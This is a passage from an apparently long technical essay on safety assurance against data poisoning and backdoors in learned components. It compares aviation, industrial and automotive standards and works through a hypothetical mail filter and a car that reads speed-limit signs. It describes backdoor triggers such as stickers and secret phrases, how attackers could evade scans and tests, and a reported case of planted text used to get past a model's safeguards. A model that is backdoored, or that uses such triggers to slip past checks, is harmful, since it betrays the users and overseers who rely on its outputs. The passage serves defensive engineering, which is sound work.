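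At worst, a language model that can operate a computer could take any sequence of actions that its permissions allow. A company can still set objectives for the whole system, such as "no payment without a person's approval", and enforce them outside the model. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is often difficult to specify what counts as a correct answer from a general-purpose model, and that checking the answer may require more AI. A simple guard is unlikely to detect that a poisoned model has given one client slightly worse legal advice, for example. The fourth view works best when the unacceptable results are actions that something simpler than the model can block.

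The method also requires more analysis than many manufacturers now do. Mitra and colleagues examined public summaries that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices had submitted to the US regulator. For over 65% of the devices, the manufacturer either did not describe how it assessed security risks or used a method that the researchers considered inadequate.

### How safety standards set assurance levels

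Step 6 needs a scale of assurance levels, and safety standards offer several. In aviation, DO-178C grades software from level A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The developer must satisfy 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. For example, tests must run every statement in the program at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

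IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, applies its four safety integrity levels to individual safety functions. In a chemical plant, an ordinary controller might regulate the pressure while a separate safety function opens a relief valve if the pressure gets too high. Each time the function is needed is called a demand. If demands come no more than once a year, a level 1 function must fail on fewer than one demand in ten. Each higher level divides that limit by ten, down to one in 10,000 at level 4. Functions needed more often have hourly failure limits instead. The controller needs no safety level if it is separate from the safety function and engineers do not claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours.

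A learned model could replace the controller in this arrangement, but an attacker who controls the model could place demands on the safety function much more often. At the limit for level 3, the function fails on one demand in 1,000, so one demand a year leads to an accident about once in 1,000 years. If the attacker can make the model raise the pressure 1,000 times a day, the same function fails about once a day. Engineers should therefore assume constant demand on any safeguard behind a part that an attacker may control, and use the hourly limits.

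ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding, and requires only ordinary quality management (QM) for lesser ones. The grade depends on how serious the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and whether the driver could prevent the harm. A failure that could kill and that few drivers could control gets D if the situation is common but only A if it is very rare. Lowering the grade because a situation is rare is hard to justify against an attacker, who can often wait for that situation or create it.

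The standard also lets two parts share a demanding requirement, provided that each part satisfies it by itself and the two are sufficiently independent.

| Original grade | Permitted ways to share it |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

Suppose a car must never steer sharply at motorway speed, and this requirement has grade D. Two B-grade parts could share it if each can block a dangerous steering command. But if one of them is a learned model under an attacker's control, only the other part, built to grade B, still protects the passengers. On the fourth view, the sensible choice is to split the requirement into D and QM, so that a conventional part meets grade D and the learned model needs only ordinary quality management (QM) for this requirement.

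The sharing rule fails if one attack can defeat both parts. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Under that definition, failures of two steering models trained on the same data count as one failure until someone shows otherwise.

### Cox's levels for AI security

*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) adapts the aviation levels to the security of AI systems. The proposal appeared in October 2024 through the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project on AI security. In aviation, engineers consider what a failure would do to the aircraft, crew and passengers. Cox replaces the aircraft with the larger system that contains the AI, the crew with the organisation that runs it, and the passengers with the people and society it affects.

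| Level | Worst result in aviation | FAA's limit per flight hour | Worst result in AI-DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | Physical harm or death; civil unrest; legal or financial collapse |
| B | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | Significant economic, social or emotional harm; failure of a mission-critical system |
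| C | Physical distress, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Economic, social or emotional harm; failure of the organisation or of a non-critical system |
| D | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | Inconvenience; the cost of an incident or of stolen data |
| E | No effect on safety | None | No impact |

AI-DAL has no frequency limits because Cox grades systems only by the consequences of failure, not by how likely an attack is. This suits poisoning, since nobody has a reliable figure for how often it happens. It also partly follows aviation practice, because the FAA sets the rigour of development by severity.

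Cox wants a scheme that regulators can apply without testing every system, and warns that rules naming particular defences would soon be out of date. Cox cites an estimate that safety-critical software can cost 20 to 30 times as much as ordinary software, which is a good reason not to demand the highest level of assurance everywhere.

The main gap is that the levels don't yet have specific requirements. Cox asks developers for a certification plan and for records showing that the system meets the requirements of its level, but leaves those requirements for experts to work out later. In aviation, DO-178C lists 71 objectives for level A, but a company that assigns its mail filter to AI-DAL B can't tell from the level whether it has to sign the data, train 1,000 models for a vote or scan the weights.

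The boundaries between levels also need refining. Only the word "significant" separates the economic harm in level B from that in level C. Any physical harm puts a system in level A, so a robot vacuum cleaner that might bruise someone's ankle would share the top level with a surgical robot. Aviation, by contrast, puts minor injuries in level C. Cox also does not explain how a safeguard elsewhere in the system affects a component's level, whereas the ISO 26262 sharing rule does.

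When poisoning is possible, a more serious problem is that Cox asks what would happen if the AI system failed totally. In one of Cox's examples, a company provides biometric checks for banks. If the service stops, customers can't reach their accounts, but if it has a backdoor, a thief might be able to log in as any customer while everything appears to work normally. The level should depend on the worst answer the system could give, which may do more harm than no answer.

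### From a system objective to a model's accuracy

An assurance level sets how carefully developers must build a part, but not how accurate the part has to be. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found that neither SACE nor AMLAS, its companion for learned components, explains in detail how to turn a system's safety requirements into requirements for a model. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) proposes a quantitative way to do this.

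Pai's example is a warning system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network detects No Entry signs in camera images, and the system alerts the pilots. The pilots are supposed to look for the signs themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. After dividing that limit among the possible causes and allowing for an average of two signs per flight, Pai limits the network's probability of missing a sign to 2 in 10,000.

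The camera has time to take 12 images of each sign, and the component confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign only if the network misses it in seven or more images. If each image has the same chance p of a miss, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is

Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. With p = 0.1, the result is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. It reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images. Measuring this rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error, takes at least 26,393 independent test images.

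This derivation explains why 90% accuracy is enough, so the developers don't have to pursue the highest accuracy they can get. Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. The formula only sets the requirement, and developers must check the finished component on realistic sequences.

Pai also treats the network's mistakes as random and assumes that nothing has adversarially altered the images. Both assumptions fail if the component is hostile. Suppose an attacker has trained the network to overlook any sign with a small blue sticker. The sticker appears in all 12 images, so the network misses the sign every time and the system raises no alert. As with the mail filter's secret phrase, ordinary test data would not reveal this behaviour.

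If a share t of the signs that aircraft encounter have the sticker, the chance of missing a sign becomes

t + (1 − t) × 0.00005.

Meeting Pai's limit would require t to be below about 0.00015, or one encounter in 6,700. Testing cannot show that t is that low, because the attacker decides how many stickers to put up and where.

Engineers can adapt the derivation by setting the component's chance of failure to 1 and checking whether the aircraft still meets its objectives. In Pai's design, the alert fails if any one element fails, so the pilots would get no warning at a sign with a sticker. This may be acceptable if the pilots actually watch for signs and can keep the aircraft out of closed areas without help. If they come to rely on the alert, it is no longer just an extra layer of protection, and the system needs a second way to detect the signs.

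The engineers would also have to consider false detections, which Pai leaves for later work. The system in the example can apply the brakes as well as warn the pilots, though Pai excludes braking from the analysis. With braking included, an attacker might prefer a trigger that makes the network report a No Entry sign during take-off. A conventional speed switch could prevent the network from braking the aircraft then by disconnecting it from the brakes above 30 knots, the maximum taxiing speed assumed in the example. The developers would then need strong evidence that the switch works, and the 90% detection rate would remain a requirement for everyday performance.

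Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, carried out a similar derivation for a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane. They started from a limit of one failure in 100 million hours and derived requirements for the model that detects lane markings. The model had to find more than 91% of the markings, and more than 99.5% of its detections had to be real. Such derivations still involve judgement. One calculation gave a required accuracy of 0.973, but they settled on 0.889 after considering other safeguards and test results.

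Shahbeigi and colleagues also recognise that a failure triggered by a specific input can recur with certainty, and that probabilistic guarantees alone cannot deal with it. They say developers must eliminate such failures during development. Developers often can't do that for a backdoor, so the system has to remain safe when the failure occurs.

### When weak evidence is enough

To decide how far to assure each control, engineers suppose that it fails completely and ask whether the system would still meet all its objectives. If it would, weak evidence for the control is enough. Otherwise, the evidence must be strong enough for the worst outcome the failure could cause.

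A data control fails completely when the attacker has put whatever they like into the training set. A certificate fails completely when the attacker has used more poison than the budget allows, and a scan fails completely when it misses a backdoor in the model.

| Control | Weak evidence is enough if | Otherwise, the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Data filters, signatures and access rules | The system meets its objectives even with a fully poisoned model | That too few poisoned examples remain to create a backdoor |
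| Certificate | The certificate only makes the model more dependable in everyday use | That the attacker cannot exceed the budget or poison the model by another route, and that the unpoisoned answer would be acceptable |
| Scan | A backdoor would cause only inconvenience | That the scanner would find a backdoor designed to evade it |

Developers of large models can supply very little of the evidence in the last column. If an objective depends on one of these controls, changing the architecture will usually help more than running more scans.

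Suppose the mail company finds that the sealed environment makes attachments slow to open, and decides to skip it for messages the filter classifies as safe. The company's first objective now depends on the filter, even though the filter itself hasn't changed. The accuracy test, the data log and the routine scan are no longer enough, since none of them can rule out a backdoor. A safer way to save time would be to skip the sealed environment only for attachments that a simple program has converted to plain text, regardless of how the filter classifies them.

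Some controls reduce the number of attacks that another safeguard has to stop. If the filter catches 98% of malware, only one malicious message in 50 reaches the sealed environment, which then has far fewer chances to fail. The company can reasonably rely on this reduction against criminals who send the same malware to everyone, but not against an attacker who may have poisoned the filter, since all of that attacker's messages could get through.

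If developers accept weak evidence for one part, they usually need strong evidence that it can't interfere with other parts. The FAA lets manufacturers do less testing on passenger entertainment systems because their failure should not affect safety. But manufacturers still have to show, for example, that such a system won't cause a fire or disrupt equipment that the aircraft needs. If the systems are kept separate by complex means, manufacturers may also need a more formal analysis. Similarly, the mail company must check that the program running the filter has no other route to customers' records, such as a shared password.

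The evidence for a guard also has to stay valid after the system is deployed. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) lists separate claims that a component's requirements are valid, that it meets them, and that it will continue to meet them. The last claim is probably the hardest to support for the sealed environment, because attackers keep finding new flaws in such software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that monitoring a system while it runs can move part of the assurance work from development to operation. The mail company would have to keep the sealed environment up to date and check regularly that every attachment still goes through it.

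The FAA's rule would also require the company to assume that the sealed environment can fail, because it is a single part. If the filter already has a backdoor, one flaw in the sealed environment is enough to expose the customers' records. A company that could not survive such a theft should add another barrier, for example by keeping the records on a network that the mail computers cannot reach.

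## A worked example: a car that reads speed-limit signs

Suppose a car maker buys a vision model that reads speed-limit signs from a front camera, and a controller sets the car's speed to match. The car is invented and its figures are illustrative. The hazard is driving far above the limit in a town. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) cites an estimate that a pedestrian is five times more likely to die in a collision at 50 km/h than at 30. The maker therefore calls a misreading dangerous if it would put the car 20 km/h or more above the limit on a town road, and allows at most one dangerous misreading per 10 million signs passed.

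A driver who passes 20 signs a day would need almost 1,400 years to pass that many, but 100,000 cars driven this much would together make about 73 dangerous misreadings a year. The target assumes that drivers notice most of these and slow down.

The law requires much less. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), a speed assistance system must determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive. That may be reasonable for a driver's aid, but passing the test is little evidence that a system avoids the rare, large errors that matter here.

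### The model on its own

In the first design, the controller always follows the model's output. Pai calls this a single channel, in which one faulty part makes the result wrong, and considers it the weakest arrangement for both reliability and safety. The model has to meet the target by itself. Even with no attacker, the maker would have to test it on about 30 million independently chosen signs, without one dangerous misreading, to be 95% confident that it does.

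Such a test would still miss a backdoor if none of the signs had the trigger on it, and the other evidence is no better:

- **Checking the training images.** The maker bought the model and may never see them. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), researchers gave a sign classifier a clean-label backdoor, which a review of the labels would miss. Speed-limit signs were generally easier to attack than others.
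- **Trusting the supplier.** *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes a backdoor hidden in a general model that a developer downloads and adapts to its own signs. The supplier could be honest, and its own images clean.
- **Voting.** Levine and Feizi's 50-model vote tolerated few changed images and misread about one traffic sign in nine.
- **Further training on clean images.** Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, tried this with 50 or 100 clean images on models with a backdoor that made signs disappear. In most cases the backdoor still worked more than 40% of the time.

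Neither a clean scan nor anything on this list comes close to supporting a claim of one in 10 million, so the maker has to change the design.

### Adding a map or a second model

In the second design, the controller raises the speed only if a digital map, built from separate data, also lists a limit at least that high. This is close to what the European Commission describes as the state of the art, which combines a camera with satellite positioning and an up-to-date map. The third design replaces the map with a second vision model that has a different architecture but is trained on the same images as the first.

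Suppose each check gets one sign in 10,000 dangerously wrong. If the failures are independent, both checks fail on the same sign once in 100 million signs (10,000 × 10,000). That is ten times better than the target, and the maker can support each check's one-in-10,000 failure rate with about 30,000 test signs.

Failures are rarely that independent. Safety engineers often use a number called the beta factor, which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, define as the fraction of a component's failures that result in a common-cause failure. If each check fails with probability p and a fraction β of its failures also affects the other check, both fail together with probability

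β × p + ((1 − β) × p)².

With p = 1 in 10,000 and β = 5%, the first term is 5 in a million and the second is less than 1 in 100 million. The two checks therefore fail together about once in 200,000 signs, which is 50 times too often. Hauge and colleagues suggest a β of 11–20% for safety equipment on oil and gas installations, so 5% isn't especially pessimistic. At 20%, the checks would fail together about once in 50,000 signs.

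To meet the target, β would have to be below about 0.09%, which means that fewer than one failure in 1,100 could be shared. To show this by testing, the maker would need to see about 3,300 failures of one check, none of them shared by the other. At one failure per 10,000 signs, that means testing about 33 million signs, slightly more than the first design needed. A second check saves testing only if the maker has some good reason besides test results to believe that the failures are separate.

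The formula does not apply when there is an attacker. If the poisoned model fails on every sign with the trigger, the system fails on those signs as often as the second check does.

| Design | Both checks fail on ordinary signs | System fails on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1 in 10,000 (only one check) | Every time |
| Model and map | 1 in 100 million if independent; 1 in 200,000 if 5% of failures are shared | As often as the map is wrong |
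| Two models, same images | The same | Nearly every time |

The last entry has some experimental support. Dunnett and colleagues trained four kinds of sign detector, including one based on transformers, on street images poisoned in the same way. The attacker changed only the data. All four detectors learned the backdoor and reported the attacker's chosen sign type for 93–97% of triggered signs, while their scores on clean images fell by only 1 to 7 points out of 100. At those rates, any two of the detectors must have made the same mistake on at least 87% of the triggered signs. On photographs of real signs with a real trigger, the rates were 80–94%.

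Some detectors often reported the true sign as well as the false one. This is more encouraging for the third design, because a controller that rejected contradictory readings would have stopped part of the attack. But two of the four detectors reported the true sign for only 3% and 6% of triggered test images, and an attacker who also controlled the training could reduce this figure to below 8% for all four.

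In the second design, a sticker on a sign doesn't affect the map, but the system still fails on one triggered sign in 10,000, which is 1,000 times too often. If only one sign in 2,000 has the sticker, the average failure rate over all signs is about 6 in 100 million, which is within the target. However, the attacker can buy the same map, find streets where its limit is too high, and put the stickers there, so that both checks fail every time at those signs.

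The map therefore has to meet the objective on its own on every town road, because the trigger might appear on any of them. Once the map does this, nobody needs to estimate β, because the two checks can't fail together more often than the map fails.

### What the map has to get right

One in 10 million is a hard target for a map too, but a map is a finite list, so someone can check all of it. Suppose it covers 2 million stretches of town road. A single stretch with a dangerously high limit and average traffic would account for one pass in 2 million, five times the target. Checking a sample could not show that errors are this rare, but a program can compare every entry with a second list. Van der Laan and colleagues report that EU rules now require speed-limit data to be accessible through national access points. If the maker uses these official records, has people survey the streets separately,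 and takes the lower limit wherever the two differ, a dangerous error remains only where both are wrong.

The two vision checks in the third design failed together because they learned from the same images, and a careless maker could recreate that problem here. A map company might get its speed limits by running a vision model over street photographs, and that model might have been trained on the same public images as the car's. The sticker could then put the same wrong limit into the map. Cars could also spread the error. The European Commission allows speed assistance systems to learn about temporary signs from other vehicles. If the maker used its own cars' readings to update the map, a poisoned model's errors could gradually enter the map that is supposed to catch them.

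Out-of-date entries alone can make the map miss the target. The Commission requires manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year. If towns lower the limit from 50 to 30 km/h on one street in 100 each year, a map updated yearly will be dangerously wrong for an average of one street in 200. Daily updates reduce this to about one in 73,000, which is still far from the target. The car has to receive the new limit before workers put up the new sign, so authorities must publish changes in advance. Where they don't, the car should leave the speed to the driver.

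The car also has to look up the right road. Where a motorway crosses above a town street, a small error in the satellite position could make the car pick the wrong one. The map check should therefore use the lowest limit of any road the car could be on.

Finally, checking only speed increases against the map doesn't protect against a missed sign. Suppose a car is doing 100 km/h on a country road and passes a 50 sign at the edge of a town. If the model doesn't see the sign, the car keeps its speed, so there is no increase to check. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built backdoors that make a model miss a sign, invent one or misread one when the attacker activates a trigger. They assumed an attacker who controls the training. Hiding signs is less reliable when the attacker can only poison the data. Dunnett and colleagues tested one such attack, which hid between 4% and 94% of triggered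 signs, depending on the detector. The maker can't count on having a resistant detector, so the map's limit must cap the car's speed at all times, whether or not the model has seen a sign.

### The written requirements

Shahbeigi and colleagues recommend that a requirement for a learned component state the conditions it applies in, the quantity to measure, the threshold, the number of inputs, and the permitted probability of failure. The maker can write the system objective in much the same way:

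*On town roads with a permanent speed limit, the car shall set itself a speed 20 km/h or more above that limit at no more than one in 10 million signs passed, even if an attacker chooses every answer the model gives.*

| Part | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Read at least 95% of undamaged signs correctly, by day and by night | A test on 5,000 new signs photographed by a separate team |
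| Map check | Give a limit no higher than the legal one for every town road the car could be on; if the position or the data is in doubt, give no limit | Comparison of every town entry with both lists; test drives where fast roads run beside or above town streets |
| Controller | Never set a speed above the map's limit; if there is no map limit, hand the speed back to the driver | Development to the highest level the hazard calls for; tests of every combination of inputs |
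| Data supply | Take town limits only from official records and human surveys, never from a sign-reading model, and deliver each reduction before the new sign goes up | An audit of where each entry came from; a comparison of delivery dates with the dates on which signs changed |

The controller's requirement is much easier to verify than any property of the model. If the sign reading, map limit and previous setting can each be one of 15 speed limits or "no answer", testers can try all 4,096 combinations. They still have to check the timing and the hardware, but they don't have to guess which phrase or sticker an attacker chose.

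The map's veto may seem to conflict with European policy. The European Commission says that an actual numerical sign should always take precedence over other information in the vehicle. A map will also sometimes be wrong because a town has raised a limit. The maker can partly reconcile the veto with the policy by having the car show the driver the sign's limit but not speed up automatically. The driver can still press the accelerator. An approval authority may or may not accept this, so the maker should ask before building it.

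### Which poisoning defences still matter

With these requirements in place, the maker needs only light assurance of the defences around the vision model. A record of where the training images came from and a routine scan are enough, because the car meets its town objective even if both fail. The maker can also drop voting, because its protection is no longer necessary and a vote that misreads one sign in nine would fail the model's 95% requirement.

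The maker needs strong evidence that the defences for the map data work, because an attacker who can change a town's limit from 50 to 100 does not need a backdoor. The maker should require signed updates, restricted write access and a second person's approval for any increase in a limit, and should repeat the full comparison after every update. Keeping bad data out is far more realistic here than with training images, because few organisations supply the map data and a person can look up the correct value of each entry.

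As in the mail system, the model must have no other way to affect the parts that check it. If the model, the map and the controller share one computer's memory, a flaw in the camera software could defeat the checks without any poisoned images.

### An attacker who makes the car brake

So far the controller accepts any reading below the map's limit because slowing down seemed safe, but it may not be. In an example from *Regula Sub-rosa*, a sticker makes a model read a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, and the car stops abruptly in the middle of the road. In the maker's design, a false reading of 30 km/h on a 100 km/h road would have a similar effect. At 3 m/s², the strongest deceleration that the European Commission allows for automatic speed control, the car would slow from 100 to 30 km/h in about 6.5 seconds. A driver following closely might not react in time.

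The maker can't solve this by requiring the map to confirm every reduction. Temporary signs at roadworks are usually missing from the map, and ignoring them would endanger the workers. The UN's rules for driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver supervises, also require the car to adopt a lower speed limit automatically when the system determines one. The manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject the change first, and the driver must be able to control any resulting change of speed.

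A workable compromise is to add a second system objective: *unless the map or the driver confirms a sign reading, that reading shall not decelerate the car at more than 0.5 m/s² or slow it to more than 30 km/h below the map's limit.* The controller's requirement then has three cases.

| Sign reading | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Above the map's limit | Keeps to the map's limit |
| Below the map's limit, not confirmed | Slows gently and asks the driver to confirm or reject the lower limit |
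| Below the previous limit, and the map confirms it | Slows at up to 3 m/s² |

On the 100 km/h road, a false reading of 30 now slows the car to 91 km/h in the five seconds a driver might take to respond. If the driver does nothing, the car reaches 70 after about 17 seconds and slows no further. At the edge of a town, where the map confirms the lower limit, the car can start braking about 100 metres before the boundary and enter at 50. Emergency braking for obstacles isn't affected, because the UN requires a separate system for it.

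The new objective also holds whatever the model outputs, so the model's requirement stays the same. But the controller's testers now also have to cover the driver's response and the rate of braking.

An attacker could still annoy drivers with repeated false readings. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that unnecessary restrictions encourage people to switch speed assistance off, which in this car would also remove the map's protection. After a driver has rejected three lower limits on one trip, the controller could therefore stop using the model and rely on the map until the next trip. It should also report where the rejected readings occurred, so that someone can inspect the signs. If the same sticker causes the model to misread a sign twice, the maker has found a reproducible failure. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that finding one during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and means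 repeating the safety process, and it would be hard to justify doing less once the cars are on the road.

The revised design still has a weakness that the maker must record as residual risk. If a town puts up a temporary 30 sign on a 50 street and an attacker hides it from the model, the map allows 50 and the car drives 20 km/h too fast past the roadworks. The system objective covers only permanent limits, so the car meets it even though it creates the hazard the maker set out to prevent. Live roadworks data from the authorities would help where it exists. Elsewhere the driver has to notice the sign, and a named manager has to decide whether relying on the driver is acceptable.

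## Fifth view: assurance levels do not fit a deliberate attacker

The assurance levels in the fourth view come from industries that mostly worry about accidents. People who hold the fifth view doubt that these levels work for poisoning, because an attacker behaves differently from a worn bearing or a programming mistake.

A bearing wears out at no particular time, usually while the parts around it are working. Someone who has planted the "heron survey" phrase can instead wait to use it until the mail company takes its sealed environment down for an upgrade.

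An attacker can also repeat whatever works. Aviation gets safer partly because airlines report failures and regulators order repairs. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which this process improves long-run safety even if the fleet keeps flying while repairs are pending. But an attacker who finds that a sticker fools one car can put up many more before anyone has investigated the first crash.

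Finally, attackers look for the least protected part, and they can see where to start when a scheme gives the mail filter the lowest level. Supporters of the fourth view can reply that the system survives the filter's worst output, but that depends on the analysts having found every route from the filter to the customers' records, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

### Whether an attack can have a probability

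Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, argues that the probabilistic approach doesn't really apply to IT security. Targeted attacks do not happen at random, past experience is a poor guide, and an assessment can change immediately when someone discovers a new vulnerability. A business can make decisions using its best guesses, but a railway needs approval from a safety authority, and subjective probabilities are hard to defend to that authority.

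There is hardly any experience with poisoning from which to estimate a rate. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report one case in *AI Integrity*, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025. The repositories were used to train DeepSeek R1, and according to the paper, the text let users get around the model's safeguards.

Some engineers put attack probabilities into safety calculations anyway. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) does this to work out which integrity level a safety function needs, though it acknowledges that calculating the probability of a security failure is debatable. It found that the resulting level was fairly stable for small probabilities if the estimate was accurate to within about one in 1,000, but nobody can estimate the chance of poisoning that precisely.

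Scoring can hide the same guess. IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. A 2015 draft of one part, which was voted down, gave an example in which engineers rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A "major" but "unlikely" attack scores 4 × 2 = 8 and calls for security level 1, while a "moderate" and "possible" attack scores 3 × 3 = 9 and calls for level 2. The numbers only rank the categories, so their product has no clear meaning. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, shows that two risks with the same score on a scale of this kind can differ by a factor of almost 1,000, and accuses the draft of "pretending unjustified accuracy".

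A further problem is that the probability of an attack depends on the design. Suppose the mail company estimates a 1% chance per year that someone poisons its filter, and on that basis lets attachments classified as safe skip the sealed environment. Poisoning the filter is now worth much more to a criminal, so the 1% estimate no longer holds. A bearing, by contrast, doesn't become more likely to fail because its designers decided to rely on it. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) makes the related point that the absence of an attack often reflects a lack of motive rather than a lack of means.

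A manager can still believe that one attack is more likely than another and spend money accordingly. The sceptics object to treating that belief as a failure rate and multiplying it by other failure rates.

### What 3 million clean tests show

It is tempting to get the missing number from testing. Suppose the mail company tries its filter on 3 million randomly chosen messages and the filter never passes any malware. If it really did so once in a million messages, the chance of a clean result would be

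(1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 5%.

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate for mail like the test mail is below about one in a million.

If the phrase "heron survey, second draft" occurs naturally in one message in a million, the test probably included it about three times. Those messages were almost certainly harmless, so "safe" was the right answer and the backdoor would go unnoticed. Only a message with both the phrase and malware would expose it. If one message in 100 carries malware, that combination occurs by chance once in 100 million messages, and the test had about a 3% chance of including one. If the trigger were a random string of 20 letters, the chance would be practically zero.

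Now the attacker sends 1,000 infected messages containing the phrase, and about 950 get through. At a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number would be 0.001. The test result was correct as an average over ordinary mail, but it doesn't apply to messages the attacker has chosen.

Bloomfield and Rushby say such a test is valid only if engineers draw the tests at random from the conditions the system will meet in use, each result is judged correctly, and the future resembles the past. They include security exposure among the things that can break the last condition. Even without an attacker, if all we know is that a system has run for n hours without a failure, the best prediction is roughly an even chance that it will run for another n hours without one. Testing alone would therefore take about 115,000 years to support the rate that aviation requires for catastrophic failures.

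*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to account for inputs that the tests did not cover. Its example is a component that may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs on German public streets. With 100,000 test images, the component must miss fewer than 149 to support this limit at 99.99% confidence. But cars sometimes cross into France, and sign designs change. The tests do not cover those inputs, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component gets all of them wrong. If 0.05% of inputs fall outside the tested range, the permitted failure rate within that range drops from 0.2% to about 0.15%.

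Under the same cautious assumption, every sign with a trigger would count as a certain failure. Kläs and colleagues estimate the share of untested inputs from records of where the cars have driven and from experts' judgement. As with Pai's taxiing aircraft, neither source can show how many signs an attacker will put stickers on.

### Faults that have no natural rate

Defenders of assurance levels can reasonably reply that a programming mistake has no natural failure rate either, because a program in the same state gives the same answer to the same input every time. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes DO-178C, which states that the likelihood of an error in software "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". It also quotes a US military standard that rejects historical data as a basis for such estimates.

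Engineers call these faults systematic, and the standards address them by requiring rigorous development. According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), tables in the standards identify methods and management processes for each integrity level. IEC 61508's numerical targets are for random hardware faults. A defender of levels can therefore accept all the sceptics' arguments about probability and propose treating poisoning as a systematic fault. The lowest level might require a record of where the data came from. The next might add signed data and a scan, and the highest a separate team that tries to poison the model.

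Aviation's record suggests that the approach works. Bloomfield and Rushby report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check software against its safety requirements, even though the checks are mainly code reviews, static analysis and testing. The accidents came from earlier mistakes, such as missing a hazard or writing a wrong requirement.

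Rigour also makes testing more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers have examined a design closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more failure-free hours, a tenfold gain that comes entirely from the earlier confidence.

Sceptics reply that rigour helps only if the prescribed activities reduce the fault in question. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety standards do not specify how effective their software methods must be. Conventional software can do without such a measure because engineers have decades of experience with reviews and tests. Machine learning has neither the measure nor the experience, so nobody can show that a new table of methods for it is as effective as the old one at the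 same assurance level.

The few existing measurements for poisoning are not encouraging. Microsoft's scanner performed well against one trigger that it could find, and Khilar's stopped identifying triggers once the attacker knew how it worked. More rigour may not help either, because running the same scan twice finds nothing new, whereas a second reviewer often finds programming errors that the first one missed.

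The rejoinder seems right for now, but experiments could weaken it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. These companies could attack 20 training runs protected by one level's measures and 20 protected by the next level's. If backdoors survived in 12 of the first group and three of the second, the levels would reflect a real difference in protection, at least against those companies' attacks.

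### Arguing each case

Adler and Klaes propose replacing fixed levels for machine learning with assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds. Their objection to fixed levels applies even without an attacker. A safety function at the top level of IEC 61508 may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but models for common classification tasks typically misclassify between one input in 1,000 and one in ten, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures.

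In their generic case, developers first argue that conventional software could hardly replace the model. They then show that the rest of the system limits the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable. Finally, they argue that the model's dangerous failures are as rare as they can reasonably make them and that the remaining failures meet a numerical target. The first two steps also help against a poisoned model, but the numerical target doesn't, for the reasons above.

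The idea is already familiar in some industries. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) notes that ISO 21434, a standard for road vehicles, requires manufacturers to produce cybersecurity arguments. If the maker of the sign-reading car followed that standard, it would need such an argument anyway.

AMLAS gives developers a more detailed method for the learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method's six stages with a model that detects traffic signs. The right-hand column below applies these stages to poisoning in the car maker's design.

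| Stage | What the developers argue | Where poisoning comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the system's safety requirements apply to this component | The map limits the speed, so the component carries little of the burden |
| 2. Requirements | How those requirements translate into performance and robustness | "Read 95% of undamaged signs" places no limit on signs with stickers |
| 3. Data | The data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Poisoned images with correct labels can pass all four checks |
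| 4. Learning | The training process was suitable | The supplier may have started from someone else's weights |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data it has not seen | The new data is unlikely to contain the trigger |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets the system's requirements once installed | Repeated misreadings of one sign may reveal a trigger |
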